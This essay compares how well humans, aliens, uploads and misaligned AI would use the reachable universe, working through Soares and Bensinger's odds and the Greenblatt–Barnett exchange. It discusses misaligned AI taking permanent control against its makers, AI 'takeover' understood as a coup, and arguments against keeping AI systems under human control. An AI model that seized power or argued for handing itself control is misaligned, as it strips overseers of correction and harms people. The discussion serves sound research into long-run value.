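# Which successors would make a good future? Ranking humans, uploads, aliens and AI systems

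## What does it mean to rank successors by how good they would be?

In discussions of the far future, a successor is whoever decides, from some point on, what happens to the reachable universe. The reachable universe is the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever get to, minus whatever other civilisations hold. A successor could be descended from present humans, built by them, or evolved in another star system. A few philosophers and AI researchers have tried to say how well different kinds of mind would do in that position. They rely on philosophical argument and rough personal estimates, because nobody has observed a technological civilisation other than our own.

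Ranking successors matters for decisions that people may face fairly soon. How much people should sacrifice to keep control of advanced AI depends on what an uncontrolled AI would do with the stars. The case for giving up advanced AI depends on how much humans could achieve without it.

### The candidates

Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI far smarter than people. Soares and Bensinger (2022), in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, compare four candidates, and other writers add uploads. That makes five:

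- humans without superintelligence, who never build an AI much smarter than themselves and never radically raise their own intelligence (Soares finds this so unlikely that he imagines someone outside the universe who keeps blocking the technology);
- humans with aligned superintelligence, who have solved the problem of aiming such a system at what they would ideally want;
- uploads, computer emulations of particular human brains that think and act as those people would;
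- evolved aliens, a species picked at random from those that arose elsewhere and survived the invention of their own AI;
- misaligned AI, a superintelligent system whose goals are not the ones its makers would want it to have.

Bensinger took "misaligned AI" to mean a system that takes permanent control after its makers fail to get exactly what they wanted. He was replying to a reader who objected that "misaligned" simply meant bad. Such a system might use its control in ways that are close to its makers' wishes or unrelated to them.

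The ranking compares how each candidate would use all those resources. The fate of people now alive on Earth has little effect on the ranking, because one planet is a tiny share of the total. How the successor came to power also has little effect. Both may matter a great deal morally, but they are separate questions.

### From an empty universe to the best one

We can set the value of an empty universe at 0 and the value of the best achievable use of the reachable universe at 1. A universe worse than nothing, such as one full of torment, falls below 0.

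Gambles define the values between 0 and 1. A future has the value 0.3 if a thoughtful judge would be indifferent between having it for certain and taking a lottery with a 30% chance of the best future and a 70% chance of nothing. This follows *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper defines a near-best future as more than twice as good as another future exactly when a 50–50 gamble between the near-best future and early human extinction is better than a guarantee of the other future. Its "best feasible future" is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so a score of 1 represents extraordinary luck and skill, not logical perfection. Its zero is human extinction, which is equivalent to an empty universe only if nobody else would ever use what humans left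 behind.

Soares and Bensinger work with seven coarser bins, and they too take the empty universe as their reference point.

| Outcome | Where it falls |
|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the achievable value |
| Weak utopia | Below that, but no worse than filling all available space with glorious, merely human civilisations |
| Pretty good | Below that, but no worse than filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
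| Conscious "meh" | Below that, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious "meh" | The same range of value, with little or no experience |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physics allows |

Only the top threshold has a number, and where the others fall is disputed. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, puts the present world and a "common-sense utopia" (abundance, freedom, peace, hardly any suffering) close together near the bottom of the scale, far below 1. A future with a low score can therefore still be very good. A contributor to the 2026 *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against imagining a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one as barren or hollow, since it could still be vastly better than the world today.

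On this scale, somebody who values common-sense utopia at 0.1 must prefer an 11% chance of the best future, with an 89% chance of extinction, to that utopia for certain. Plenty of people would refuse the bet, and by this definition their refusal means that they value the utopia at more than 0.1. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that, if most wonderful-looking futures fall far short of the best, then for many of those futures one should prefer a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction to getting that future for certain. They also admit that their view does not seem intuitively obvious when value is defined this way.

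### Expected value, given control

No kind of mind leads to a single outcome, so the score of a kind K is an average over the outcomes o that it might bring about:

$$EV(K)=\sum_{o} P(o \mid K \text{ in control})\cdot V(o)$$

Here V(o) is the value of the outcome on the scale, and P is the probability of that outcome if K is in charge. For example, a hypothetical species with a 20% chance of making a universe worth 0.8, a 70% chance of one worth 0.1 and a 10% chance of one worth −0.5 has an expected value of 0.16 + 0.07 − 0.05 = 0.18. This is the same as the expected value of a species that reliably produces a universe worth 0.18. Anyone who gives extra weight to avoiding hellish outcomes will want to see the whole distribution, not only the sum.

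Judging each kind of successor as if it were "in control" separates its values from its strength. Soares guesses that humans who never built superintelligence would keep their share of the universe only 20% of the time. Evolved aliens would overrun them 50% of the time, and misaligned AI built by aliens would do so the remaining 30%. His forecast for such humans is therefore a weighted average of three outcomes, and someone else is in control 80% of the time. Suppose, for simplicity, that humans in control would make a universe worth 0.3 and the conquerors would make one worth nothing. The average would be 0.06, and using it to judge human values would underrate them by a factor of five.

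MacAskill separates the same two things when he asks where effort should go. He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a roughly worthless future, and that the future would be worth 0.1 out of 1 if it does, which gives an expected value of 0.08. Making survival certain would add 0.02. Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 0.72, or 36 times as much. But he counts permanent takeover by misaligned AI among the roughly worthless futures, which already takes a position on one of the five candidates. If all the danger came from such AI, and the AI would in fact make a universe worth 0.05, preventing the takeover would gain only half as much as in his calculation.

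Conditioning on a successor being in control also means considering how it came to be in control. MacAskill points out that a world that only just escapes catastrophe is more likely than average to be badly coordinated, so its future is probably worse too. Similarly, an AI that seizes power may differ from one that people would have chosen to trust with it, even if both count as misaligned. The formula should therefore use the outcomes expected from the kind of mind that actually ends up in charge.

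### Good by which standard?

So far V(o) is a blank. Writers fill it in at least three ways, and they do not always say which one they mean.

Some judge successors by what people alive today want, given their current knowledge and attachments. Most everyday pictures of utopia are based on this standard, and they tend to show a familiar society with its worst flaws removed.

Others judge by extrapolated values, meaning what a person or a species would want if it knew more, thought longer and were more as it wished to be. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called this "coherent extrapolated volition" and proposed starting from all living humans, weighted equally. In the discussion under Soares and Bensinger's essay, a reader complained that this adds the hard question of whose wishes to extrapolate to the hard question of which outcome would satisfy them. Bensinger answered that he expects the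 process to reach the same result from his brain alone as from everybody's, partly because his selfish wants would be satisfied almost at once, leaving the rest of the cosmos for other minds. This is a hopeful guess about psychology. Adrià Moret objects to starting from humans alone, because animals and future digital minds will also live with the results. He proposes extrapolating the wishes of sentient beings in general. Bensinger leaves some room for this, since an extrapolated humanity could decide to defer to a wider group.

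A third approach is impartial. Total utilitarians add up the wellbeing of every being that has any, wherever it lives and whatever its body is made of. They still have to define wellbeing, which could mean pleasant experience, satisfied preferences or a list of objective goods such as knowledge and friendship. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that these definitions support much the same choices today, but would support different ones for a civilisation able to design its own citizens.

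These standards can agree. MacAskill suggests that someone who doubts there are moral facts can read the "correct" view as "the preferences I'd have given some ideal reflective process". Forethought noted in a 2026 newsletter that, on many philosophical views, what is objectively valuable is just what people would want on ideal reflection. The extrapolated and impartial standards would agree if reflection turned everyone into a total utilitarian, but nobody knows whether it would.

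One imaginary successor is a human civilisation of a hundred billion happy, free people who stay near the Sun and leave the other stars alone. Another is an AI that took over against its makers' wishes, let humanity die out, and filled every galaxy in reach with minds in steady bliss that have no friends, projects or curiosity. Most people, going by what they want now, would choose the humans. A total utilitarian who equates wellbeing with pleasant experience would choose the AI by an enormous margin, because on that view a single galaxy of such minds could be worth billions of times as much as a future confined to one solar system. The same utilitarian would rate the AI 0 if its minds felt nothing. People who had reflected for a thousand years might be appalled by both the unused galaxies of the first future and the empty bliss of the second.

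Much disagreement about AI successors may come from people using different standards. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett (2024) adopts the utilitarian standard and suspects that people rank unaligned AI low on it because they picture a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of a machine that turns everything into paperclips. Even if he is right, someone who judges successors by the preferences people have now may not be persuaded to rank such AI higher.

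The choice of standard also settles part of the ranking in advance. If the standard is extrapolated values, humans with aligned superintelligence score close to 1 almost by definition, because "aligned" means aimed at what they would ideally want. Bensinger more or less conceded this, since he expected disagreement about that candidate to be mostly about what people mean by words like "ideally" and "good". Substantive disagreement begins with the other candidates.

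### Deserving concern and deserving control

In a 2018 essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two properties that are easy to confuse. An AI may have preferences whose satisfaction humans would regard as morally desirable. It may also be a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for its own sake. Either property can occur without the other. A conscious tyrant who enjoys cruelty is a moral patient, so torturing him would be wrong, but putting him in charge would be a terrible decision. An AI with no feelings that worked tirelessly to fill the galaxies with thriving people would make an excellent ruler, even though it would have no welfare to protect.

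For the long-run future, Christiano cares mostly about a ruler's preferences, because the ruler's own experiences occupy only a tiny part of the universe, while its preferences determine what happens to the rest. A reader of his essay reasonably replied that perhaps no ruler will decide the future. It may instead be shaped by evolution and competition among many artificial creatures with muddled preferences and rich experiences, and what they feel would then make up much of its value directly.

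Christiano worried that compassion would lead people from "we should care about the welfare of AI" to "we should be happy with whatever the AI chooses to do". He thought the usual comparison of AI systems to children encouraged this, and that comparing them to corporations was equally accurate. An automated PepsiCo, for example, could spread through space pursuing some goal descended from profit. Developers may also be able to train systems to seem sympathetic, which would make anyone who resisted a handover look like a monster. Christiano's own test for a good successor, which concerns its fitness to rule rather than its capacity to suffer, is whether he would rather give it the world than accept a 10% risk of extinction on the way to an aligned AI.

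He granted that the opposite error is possible too, and that humans can be terrible to creatures that deserve better. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) treat the two errors as dangers that interact. They argue that if developers create AI systems that merit moral concern, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting unaligned ones threaten humanity. So the distinction is sound, but it does not remove the practical conflict, because a being may be unfit to rule and still have a strong complaint about how its makers keep it from ruling.

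### Is it parochial to judge by human values?

At a birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, according to a press account that Scott Alexander discusses in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). The same accusation could be made against any ranking of successors, because humans who choose the standard are likely to choose one that favors humans.

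Soares (2023), in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, replies by dividing human desires into two sorts. Some are selfish, like his liking for vanilla ice cream. Others are inclusive, like the wish that everyone should have ice cream they enjoy and that alien minds should get their alien satisfactions. He wants the future to satisfy the inclusive desires, and would consider it a success if strange minds filled it with kinds of fun he could barely follow. But these are still desires that humans happen to have. Cosmopolitan value, which counts the good of all minds however strange, is not a value that all minds hold. Humans may think fondly of an alien ant-queen and hope that she gets what she wants, but that doesn't make her think fondly of them.

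Cosmopolitanism also doesn't mean approving of every goal equally, because a cosmopolitan who did that would have no preferences by which to rank successors. Soares and Bensinger imagine ant-people about to wipe out a gentler species that has not yet developed technology. Caring about both species means protecting the weaker one, and giving up some compassion for the victims to compromise with the ant-people would be a strange sort of tolerance. Soares and Bensinger also deny that there is any standard outside all minds. They say that even the thought that present human values are flawed must rest on some deeper value that human brains somehow point to.

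This seems enough to answer the charge of prejudice in favour of biological beings. It does not show that other minds lack cosmopolitan values, and Soares says that he is stating his position on that point, not arguing for it. Some of his readers hope that any sufficiently reflective AI would arrive at something like concern for all sentient beings. Christiano, commenting on the same essay, thought that it missed the better case for letting AI values prevail, which he associated with the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Richard Sutton. In his summary of that case, humans and AI systems probably do want different things, but humans should not make huge sacrifices, or keep AI systems as permanent servants, to make sure that human wishes win. Humans would not want that treatment if the roles were reversed, and they benefit from ancestors who put up with changes in values. Because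 this argument is about fairness between two parties, someone could accept everything Soares says about where cosmopolitan values come from and still find it persuasive.

Fairness also counts against a successor that would take over by force. Alexander imagines a fleet of aliens, more advanced than humans, conscious, individual and full of hopes, on its way to kill everybody and take the Earth's resources. He thinks people should fight it if they can, and he bets that even Page would agree. His reason is that the aliens would violate the right to life, liberty and property, however splendid their civilisation. A successor that ranked highly for what it would do with the universe would therefore still not be entitled to seize it. Alexander says he would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that did not want to replace humans by force.

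## What order has been proposed, and how large are the gaps?

In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, Soares and Bensinger rank every candidate except uploads. They put humans with aligned superintelligence first, then humans without superintelligence, then evolved aliens, then misaligned AI. Soares has a "vague intuition" that the value of the future drops by a big factor at each step. He guesses that the drops would remain even if we excluded alien species that would be cruel or would fill space with something pointless.

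He says with little hedging that misaligned AI would do drastically worse than a random alien species. He thinks it only plausible that aliens would do drastically worse than unassisted humans, and finds this much harder to predict. He draws advice from each gap. If misaligned AI is far worse than aliens, solving alignment is very important. If aliens are far worse than humans, people shouldn't let themselves die out in the hope that somebody else will use the stars well, and they shouldn't try to build AI by imitating evolution. If humans on their own are far worse than humans with aligned superintelligence, they shouldn't give up the technology forever.

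Soares ranks humans without a superintelligence just above aliens who have solved their own alignment problem and so have a superintelligence working for them. He is betting that the difference in values outweighs an enormous difference in ability. Given the choice between a great deal of what an alien ant-queen wants and a small amount of badly implemented human fun, he would choose the fun, though not confidently.

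### The odds

Bensinger asked Soares how likely each of their seven outcomes, from Strong Utopia to Strong Dystopia, would be under each candidate. Soares answered in odds, and Bensinger converted them to rounded percentages, writing "~0" for anything above 0% but below 0.5%. Soares calls the figures "very rough, unstable, and off-the-cuff" and says they did not come from a quantitative model. He published them because they are a little more informative than words like "likely".

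For humans with aligned superintelligence, Soares puts almost all of the odds on Strong Utopia. This resembles a view that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a Forethought paper, describes as common among people who expect superintelligence. On this view, the outcome is all or nothing and depends on alignment alone. The paper itself argues that people need to prepare for much more than alignment. But Soares's near-certainty comes largely from the definition of "aligned", as Bensinger more or less conceded.

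Soares expects most alien universes to be "pretty good" or "meh", partly because he suspects many aliens feel nothing. He gives aliens roughly a one-in-twenty chance of producing a Weak Dystopia, a universe worse than an empty one. He expects misaligned AI to produce a wasteland, with the stars turned into something like tiny molecular squiggles. He puts Strong Dystopia at "~0" for every candidate, since it would require a successor actively working against everything humans care about.

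The odds for humans without superintelligence are harder to interpret because they combine futures ruled by humans (20%), evolved aliens (50%) and misaligned AI built by aliens (30%). Soares guesses that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI, so he expects some of the conquerors to be AIs that had already replaced their makers.

Soares gives separate odds for the case in which nobody conquers the humans. From Strong Utopia down to Weak Dystopia, they are 10 : 50 : 2 : 5 : 5 : 1. The two kinds of utopia get 60 parts out of 73, or 82%. Soares says that people around him tend to expect humans left to themselves to create dystopias or kill themselves off, but he thinks humans would probably do fine.

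His optimism depends on people being free to leave. If groups can always leave a collapsing system and try organising themselves differently, he expects even people of present-day intelligence to eventually use a great many stars well. They would do much of what a superintelligence would have done, but very slowly and with the cooperation of enormous numbers of people. If nobody can leave, he thinks there is a big chance that humanity gets stuck in a bad state and never takes much advantage of the stars.

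### From odds to a single score

Soares and Bensinger don't say how much each outcome is worth, apart from the 95% threshold for Strong Utopia. To get an expected value, we have to supply the missing numbers. Suppose that Strong Utopia is worth 1, Weak Utopia 0.5, Pretty Good 0.1, Conscious "meh" 0.01, Unconscious "meh" 0 and Weak Dystopia −0.1. These values are only for illustration. The calculation for humans who keep control then looks like this:

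| Outcome | Odds | Probability | Assumed value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | 10 | 13.7% | 1 | 0.137 |
| Weak Utopia | 50 | 68.5% | 0.5 | 0.342 |
| Pretty Good | 2 | 2.7% | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| Conscious "meh" | 5 | 6.8% | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Unconscious "meh" | 5 | 6.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Weak Dystopia | 1 | 1.4% | −0.1 | −0.001 |
| Total | 73 | 100% | | 0.48 |

The same assumed values give about 0.057 for aliens and 0.001 for misaligned AI. For humans without superintelligence, including the cases where somebody conquers them, the score is

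$$0.2\times 0.48+0.5\times 0.057+0.3\times 0.001\approx 0.125$$

More than three-quarters of that 0.125 comes from the one case in five where humans stay in charge.

| Successor | What Soares expects | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|
| Humans with aligned superintelligence | Strong Utopia, almost certainly | Close to 1 |
| Humans without superintelligence, if they keep control | Usually Weak Utopia | 0.48 |
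| Humans without superintelligence, allowing for conquest | A mixture of three rulers | 0.125 |
| Evolved aliens | Mostly "pretty good" or "meh" | 0.057 |
| Misaligned AI | A wasteland | 0.001 |

At these scores, a galaxy run by humans with aligned superintelligence is worth about as much as seventeen run by aliens, or a thousand run by misaligned AI. Soares also says people shouldn't be indifferent about whether a particular galaxy goes to them or to an alien neighbour. If humanity's share were three times as large as the neighbour's, he would probably not hand over stars to make the shares equal, although he thinks humans care a great deal about fairness.

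The alien score of 0.057 is for a future in which aliens take everything and no humans are left to meet them. It doesn't measure the value of a future in which humans and aliens coexist. Soares suspects that much of the good in alien civilisations would come from their contact with ours, and he would welcome meeting them even though humans would then control less of the universe.

### How much do the gaps depend on the assumed values?

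The score for humans who keep control depends mostly on Weak Utopia, which supplies about 70% of it. Futures in that category could be worth anywhere from almost nothing, compared with the best future, to nearly 0.95, so the score could be anywhere from about 0.14 to about 0.79. MacAskill, who puts a common-sense utopia near the bottom of the scale, would presumably choose a value towards the lower end.

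The score can't fall much below 0.14, though, because the odds include a 13.7% chance of Strong Utopia. This fits poorly with Soares's claim that giving up superintelligence would make the future "orders of magnitude worse". If humans kept control, the loss would be at most a factor of about seven, unless the dystopias were extremely bad. Counting the risk of conquest, it could reach a factor of about thirty-six, which barely qualifies as "orders of magnitude", and only if Weak Utopia is worth very little. Soares made up the odds quickly, so perhaps he would lower the 13.7% if he noticed the mismatch.

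The alien score depends much more on the value of Pretty Good, and 0.1 may seem high for a universe that might hold nothing better than fairly happy present-day lives. If it were 0.001, the score for humans who keep control would drop by less than 0.003, while the alien score would lose a large part of its total. The gap between them, a factor of eight in the example, would then be much wider.

If a Weak Dystopia is worth less than about −1.1, instead of −0.1, the bottom two candidates swap places and aliens score below misaligned AI. Someone who assigns it a value below −1 would rather have an empty universe than toss a coin between the best future and a Weak Dystopia. Many people would refuse that coin toss if the dystopia involved widespread torment. Soares would probably reply that most universes in this category are far less bad, since he says that aliens whose rule is worse than nothing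 are still "an immensely far cry" from the worst possible rulers.

Soares admits that a random alien world could turn out worse than a random AI world. Aliens who share some of our concerns are more likely than an indifferent machine to produce what we love, but also more likely to produce what we hate, because a species has to know about suffering, or at least care about it in some way, before it can set out to cause it. He guesses that these shared concerns help more than they hurt.

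The score for misaligned AI is the most sensitive to rounding because it is so close to zero. A 0.5% chance of Strong Utopia, about the most that "~0" allows, would add 0.005 and make the score six times as large. Aliens would then be worth about nine times as much as misaligned AI, instead of 57 times. If Strong Dystopia is worth −1, a 0.1% chance of it would cancel the original score of 0.001. We therefore can't tell from rounded odds whether misaligned AI would be slightly better or slightly worse than an empty universe.

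### Greenblatt and Barnett

A later exchange produced the same order with much smaller gaps. In *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, Barnett (2023) asked Effective Altruism Forum readers for the best case that AI has a substantial chance of causing catastrophe this century. He said he disagreed with most of them on issues including how bad it would be for humans to lose power. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in December 2023 that he would be "reasonably happy" to turn the universe over to aliens, and expected this to keep perhaps 50–90% of the value of human control. For AI systems that take over, he suggested 10–30% of that value.

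Barnett called this "pretty bizarre", because developers train AI systems on human data and will presumably try hard to align them, whereas nothing comparable pushes aliens towards human values. He said it was a bit like preferring aliens to our own genetically engineered descendants, and he suspected a bias towards beings that evolved. Greenblatt replied that he was talking only about AI systems that succeed in taking over, and that a takeover is strong evidence that their developers failed to give them the intended values. Barnett didn't think the evidence was strong.

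Greenblatt and Barnett disagreed partly over the meaning of "takeover". Greenblatt meant something like a coup, in which AI systems break the law or subvert the normal ways of transferring power, and he gave this about a 25% chance. Barnett found the term very ambiguous. Under some definitions he considered AI takeover nearly inevitable and not inherently bad, and under others he considered it bad but not particularly likely. They also disagreed about what Christiano's 2018 essay on unaligned AI implied. Greenblatt recommended it as the best treatment of the subject, while Barnett thought it supported his own position.

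When Greenblatt asked for numbers, Barnett gave AI built tomorrow 100% if aligned and 15% if not. For AI built in a hundred years, he gave 50% if aligned and 25% if not. He added that he hadn't thought much about the exact figures. His 15% falls inside Greenblatt's range, so their figures for unaligned AI hardly differ. They disagree mainly about aliens, for whom Barnett gave no figure.

| | Soares, with the illustrative values | Greenblatt | Barnett |
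|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as 1 | The best achievable future | Human control | Aligned AI built tomorrow |
| Evolved aliens | 0.057 | 0.5–0.9 | No figure |
| Misaligned AI | 0.001 | 0.1–0.3 | 0.15 if built tomorrow, 0.25 if built in 100 years |

The columns use different units, so some of the apparent disagreement may not be real. Greenblatt measures value relative to what humans would actually achieve if they stayed in charge. He imagines them using AI for a huge amount of research and philosophy before deciding what to do, and perhaps deferring to wiser beings in the end. He doesn't imagine a universe full of people. In his ideal future, a trillionth of all resources would be enough to let every living human go on living for as long as they liked, though he is sympathetic to setting aside as much as a thousandth.

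Human control in this sense might still fall far short of the best future, which is why MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that avoiding catastrophe is not enough. Suppose human control is worth 0.1 on a scale where the best achievable future is worth 1. MacAskill uses that figure in his example of a future that avoids being worthless. Greenblatt's aliens would then be worth between 0.05 and 0.09, a range that includes the 0.057 from Soares's odds. Greenblatt may therefore think no better of aliens than Soares does, and only think less of humans. Their estimates of misaligned AI would still differ by a factor of 10 to 30.

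Barnett uses yet another unit, which covers more than what happens to the reachable universe. When another reader asked why aligned AI would lose half its value over a century, he explained that he cares less about humanity as a species than about people who exist now, their communities and relationships, their present values, and sentient life having good experiences. Much of this will be gone in a hundred years. His 15% therefore doesn't mean that unaligned AI would achieve 15% of the value possible in the reachable universe.

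His figures would also support very different decisions. Imagine a choice between building AI tomorrow and waiting a century for AI that is certain to be aligned. With Barnett's numbers, building tomorrow is better whenever the chance of alignment is above 41%, since

$$0.41\times 100+0.59\times 15\approx 50$$

Someone who cares only about how the reachable universe is eventually used would lose very little by delaying AI. Greenblatt thinks people who put the long-run future first should probably keep delaying it until another year would reduce the chance of catastrophe by only 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points.

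### How much weight can the numbers bear?

None of these estimates is based on observations of superintelligent successors or alien civilisations. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, an essay on LessWrong, compares the study of superintelligence to astrobiology, which still has nothing to experiment on. It notes that many basic intuitions in this area come from science fiction. Soares recommends two science fiction stories to readers who want to see how different alien minds could be. Stories can show that a kind of mind is conceivable, but they are little evidence of how common it is.

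Very little work has gone into the numbers, either. Greenblatt said he had spent perhaps one working day on how much worse AI takeover would be than human control. He guessed that all the people whose judgement he would want to rely on had together spent less than three working years on it. Soares says he might change many of his figures after a few more minutes of thought. So Greenblatt's range of 10–30% shouldn't be read like a survey's margin of error, and the fact that he and Soares agree on the order is weak evidence that it is right.

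The figures are more useful for finding which disagreements would change a decision. Suppose humans in control would achieve close to the best future. If a future run by misaligned AI is worth 0.001, a takeover loses 99.9% of the value, and if it is worth between 0.1 and 0.3, a takeover loses 70–90%. The estimates differ by a factor of at least a hundred, but most of the value is lost either way. MacAskill can therefore treat misaligned takeover as a "roughly zero-value" future, alongside extinction, without much changing the case for preventing it.

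The disagreement about aliens has larger consequences. On the scores derived from Soares's odds, replacing a misaligned AI with a random alien species would gain about 0.056 of the value of the best future. On Greenblatt's figures, it would gain between 0.2 and 0.8 of the value of human control. If Greenblatt is right, it matters far more than Soares's odds imply whether aliens or a human-built AI would control the stars after a disaster on Earth.

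## Which kinds of mind are likely to have values like ours?

Barnett suspects that people who prefer aliens to misaligned AI are biased towards beings that evolved. There is an argument behind the preference, though, and it starts from how minds get their values. Natural selection produced human values, and it would also have produced the values of any species that arose on another planet. Developers make AI systems in a different way. If similar processes tend to have similar results, aliens should share more of our values than AI systems do. (Whether a successor has to share our values to make a good future is a separate question.)

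### Evolution and training

Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, but it gave people many separate desires, such as those for food, sex, friendship and status, rather than one overriding wish for descendants. These desires led to descendants in the conditions where people's ancestors lived, and people still follow them when no descendants result, as when they have sex using contraception. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, claims that people regularly trade genetic fitness for other things, and presents this as the uncontroversial part of its argument.

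Soares calls these fragments "shatterings" of the original target. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, he expects an alien species' fragments to differ from ours, but to overlap with them more than a misaligned AI's would. He compares evolution with gradient descent, which trains modern AI by making many small adjustments to the numbers inside a network, each slightly improving its performance.

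Evolution works through a genome, which is far too small to specify every connection in a brain, so it can only encode some compact drives and let the brain learn the rest, while gradient descent adjusts an AI system's connections directly. Soares also thinks aliens are more likely than AI systems to have come through "societal bottlenecks", presumably periods in which creatures that couldn't live together died out.

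Evolution and AI training differ most in what they target. Evolution builds patterns that last and multiply over generations, and a creature that does this will probably care about its own safety, its young and its allies. AI developers choose tasks that they hope will require intelligence, and those tasks need not involve young or allies. Soares therefore expects the fragments of an AI's training target to contain less that humans would recognise as good.

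He finds it plausible that aliens' values have "lots of overlap" with ours and also plausible that they have almost none, whereas for misaligned AI he finds only almost no overlap plausible. The list of things that 90% of spacefaring species have in common might be very short. His best guess is that many more species would turn galaxies into something strange and worth celebrating than into something worthless, but he is generalising from a single example.

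### When does kindness to strangers evolve?

A mind that shared only our liking for food and safety wouldn't do much for the rest of the universe, but one that also cared about other minds would do more. Soares suggests that this concern evolves under three conditions, which he calls sociality, stupidity and speed.

Sociality means an individual's success depends on more than its own family. A creature that deals only with close relatives gains nothing by caring about strangers. Stupidity means individuals can't work out exactly how much each exchange will help them reproduce. If they could, they would help others only when it benefited themselves. Our ancestors had to rely on a rough tendency to like and help those around them, which also led them to help people who could never return the favour. Speed means the species becomes a civilisation before natural selection removes this unrewarded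 generosity.

Nobody knows how often the three conditions occur together. Soares tentatively guesses that many alien species would be grudging trading partners who would kill us if we were weaker, and that a smaller number would be friendly. Advanced AI seems to fit the conditions badly. It may be clever enough to calculate what each exchange is worth, and its developers can keep training it until it loses any generosity that reduces its reward.

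A commenter on *The curious case of pretty good human inner/outer alignment*, a LessWrong post, prefers an explanation from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Genes spread outwards from the place where they first appear, so neighbours tend to behave alike, and a helpful creature mostly meets other helpful creatures. Suppose that helping costs the helper c and gives the recipient b. Let r be the extra chance that a helper, compared with a non-helper, has of meeting someone helpful. Helping then spreads when

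$$r\,b>c$$

If help benefits the recipient five times as much as it burdens the helper, then r, the correlation between their choices, only has to exceed 0.2 for helping to be worthwhile. The commenter doubts that this would make powerful AI kind to people, because the AI did not grow up among us and has little reason to think its choices are correlated with ours. Copies of a single AI would have an r close to 1, so they could cooperate well with each other and remain indifferent to everyone else.

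Some researchers are more hopeful, pointing out that sociopaths haven't taken over the human population. People are good at spotting someone who wants a deal but doesn't care about them, so real caring helps a person succeed. It might also help a young AI that people reward for getting along with others. Soares (2022), in *Niceness is unnatural*, gives four reasons to doubt this.

Kindness helped our ancestors by winning them trust and allies, but a mind could get the same benefits from a reputation for honesty, from letting others read its thoughts, or from merging completely with its allies. Human kindness also has many details that could have been different, such as how far we adopt someone else's goals, how long our patience lasts, which kinds of cheating bother us, and what separates tolerance from friendship. A mind that filled in these details differently might do something we wouldn't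 call kindness.

His third reason is that an AI may lack empathy. People plausibly understand others with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves, which would explain why imagining someone else's pain can hurt. An AI may have nothing closely corresponding to pain, and it may represent people in a completely different way from how it represents itself. It could then predict human pain accurately without being troubled by it.

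The fourth reason is reflection. An AI might notice that it is kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. It could resolve this inconsistency by extending its kindness to distant people or by abandoning kindness altogether. Soares thinks that small differences in how a mind resolves such conflicts can lead to large differences in what it ends up wanting.

Most of this counts against aliens as well. They would also have filled in the details of kindness under their own conditions, and would also reflect. The essay argues well that kindness is a narrow target, but less convincingly that aliens hit it much more often than AI systems do. The second claim depends mainly on the point about empathy. An evolved brain that is short of energy has a reason to reuse its model of itself when it thinks about its neighbours, but a trained network may have no such reason.

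### The Babyeaters

In *Three Worlds Collide*, a science fiction novella that Soares recommends, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines a species that evolved cooperation in a horrible way. The first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, explains how.

The aliens' ancestors had hundreds of young at a time, as many fish do. They began farming when they were about as clever as chimpanzees, and each tribe kept all its young in a common pen, without enough food for them all. Every adult wanted as many of its own young as possible in the pen, but the tribe raised more survivors if the adults ate most of the young early. Tribes therefore came to treat any parent who hid or spared a child as a traitor. The species evolved strong emotions that enforced this rule and later reused them for honour, friendship and loyalty, and its word for "good" literally means "to eat children".

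The children can talk, and they scream as the adults eat them. Their parents love them and regard overcoming that love as the noblest sacrifice. The species could use technology to have fewer children but chooses not to. It also values science and art, and it has had no wars since those who accepted the scientific method killed everyone who didn't.

The story is very weak evidence about real aliens. Yudkowsky told readers that he needed baby-eating aliens for the plot and made up the evolutionary explanation afterwards. One reader objected that parents feeding only their own young would be a much simpler solution. But the story does show that a species could share our honour, friendship and love of children, and combine them into something most people would want to stop.

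### What must the founders of a spacefaring civilisation have in common?

We might get a narrower range of alien values by considering only the aliens that could take much of the universe. Those species must spread through space, and within each of them a small group may decide what happens next. Riché (2025), in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, introduces a series of posts about these groups, which he calls founders. He defines a civilisation's founders as the smallest group whose traits would give 80% of the predictive power of the whole civilisation's traits. On Earth they might be the ten people with the most influence over AI, or the top ten thousand. He gives more weight to founders whose descendants take more resources.

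Founders must win a series of competitions, and Riché thinks that in several of them the winner takes almost everything. The first is between forms of life. Estimates of how fast a form of life produces spacefaring civilisations are uncertain by dozens of orders of magnitude, so two forms are unlikely to have similar rates. The faster one would usually appear much earlier and more often, and take most of the resources before the other got started. Riché expects the winner to use carbon and water, which are made of common elements and allow versatile chemistry.

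The table lists all seven competitions. Riché's claims are mostly about abilities and circumstances, so the last column is an interpretation.

| Competition between | Likely winners | Bearing on values |
|---|---|---|
| Forms of life | Life based on carbon and water | Very little |
| Planets | Worlds of moderate size, with land, moving tectonic plates and a fairly stable climate | Very little |
| Species | Large-brained, social land animals that can grasp things and hunt together | Some concern for members of the group |
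| Regions | Places with easy farming, energy and trade | Very little |
| States | Rich, technically advanced societies with economic and political freedom | Some respect for individual choice |
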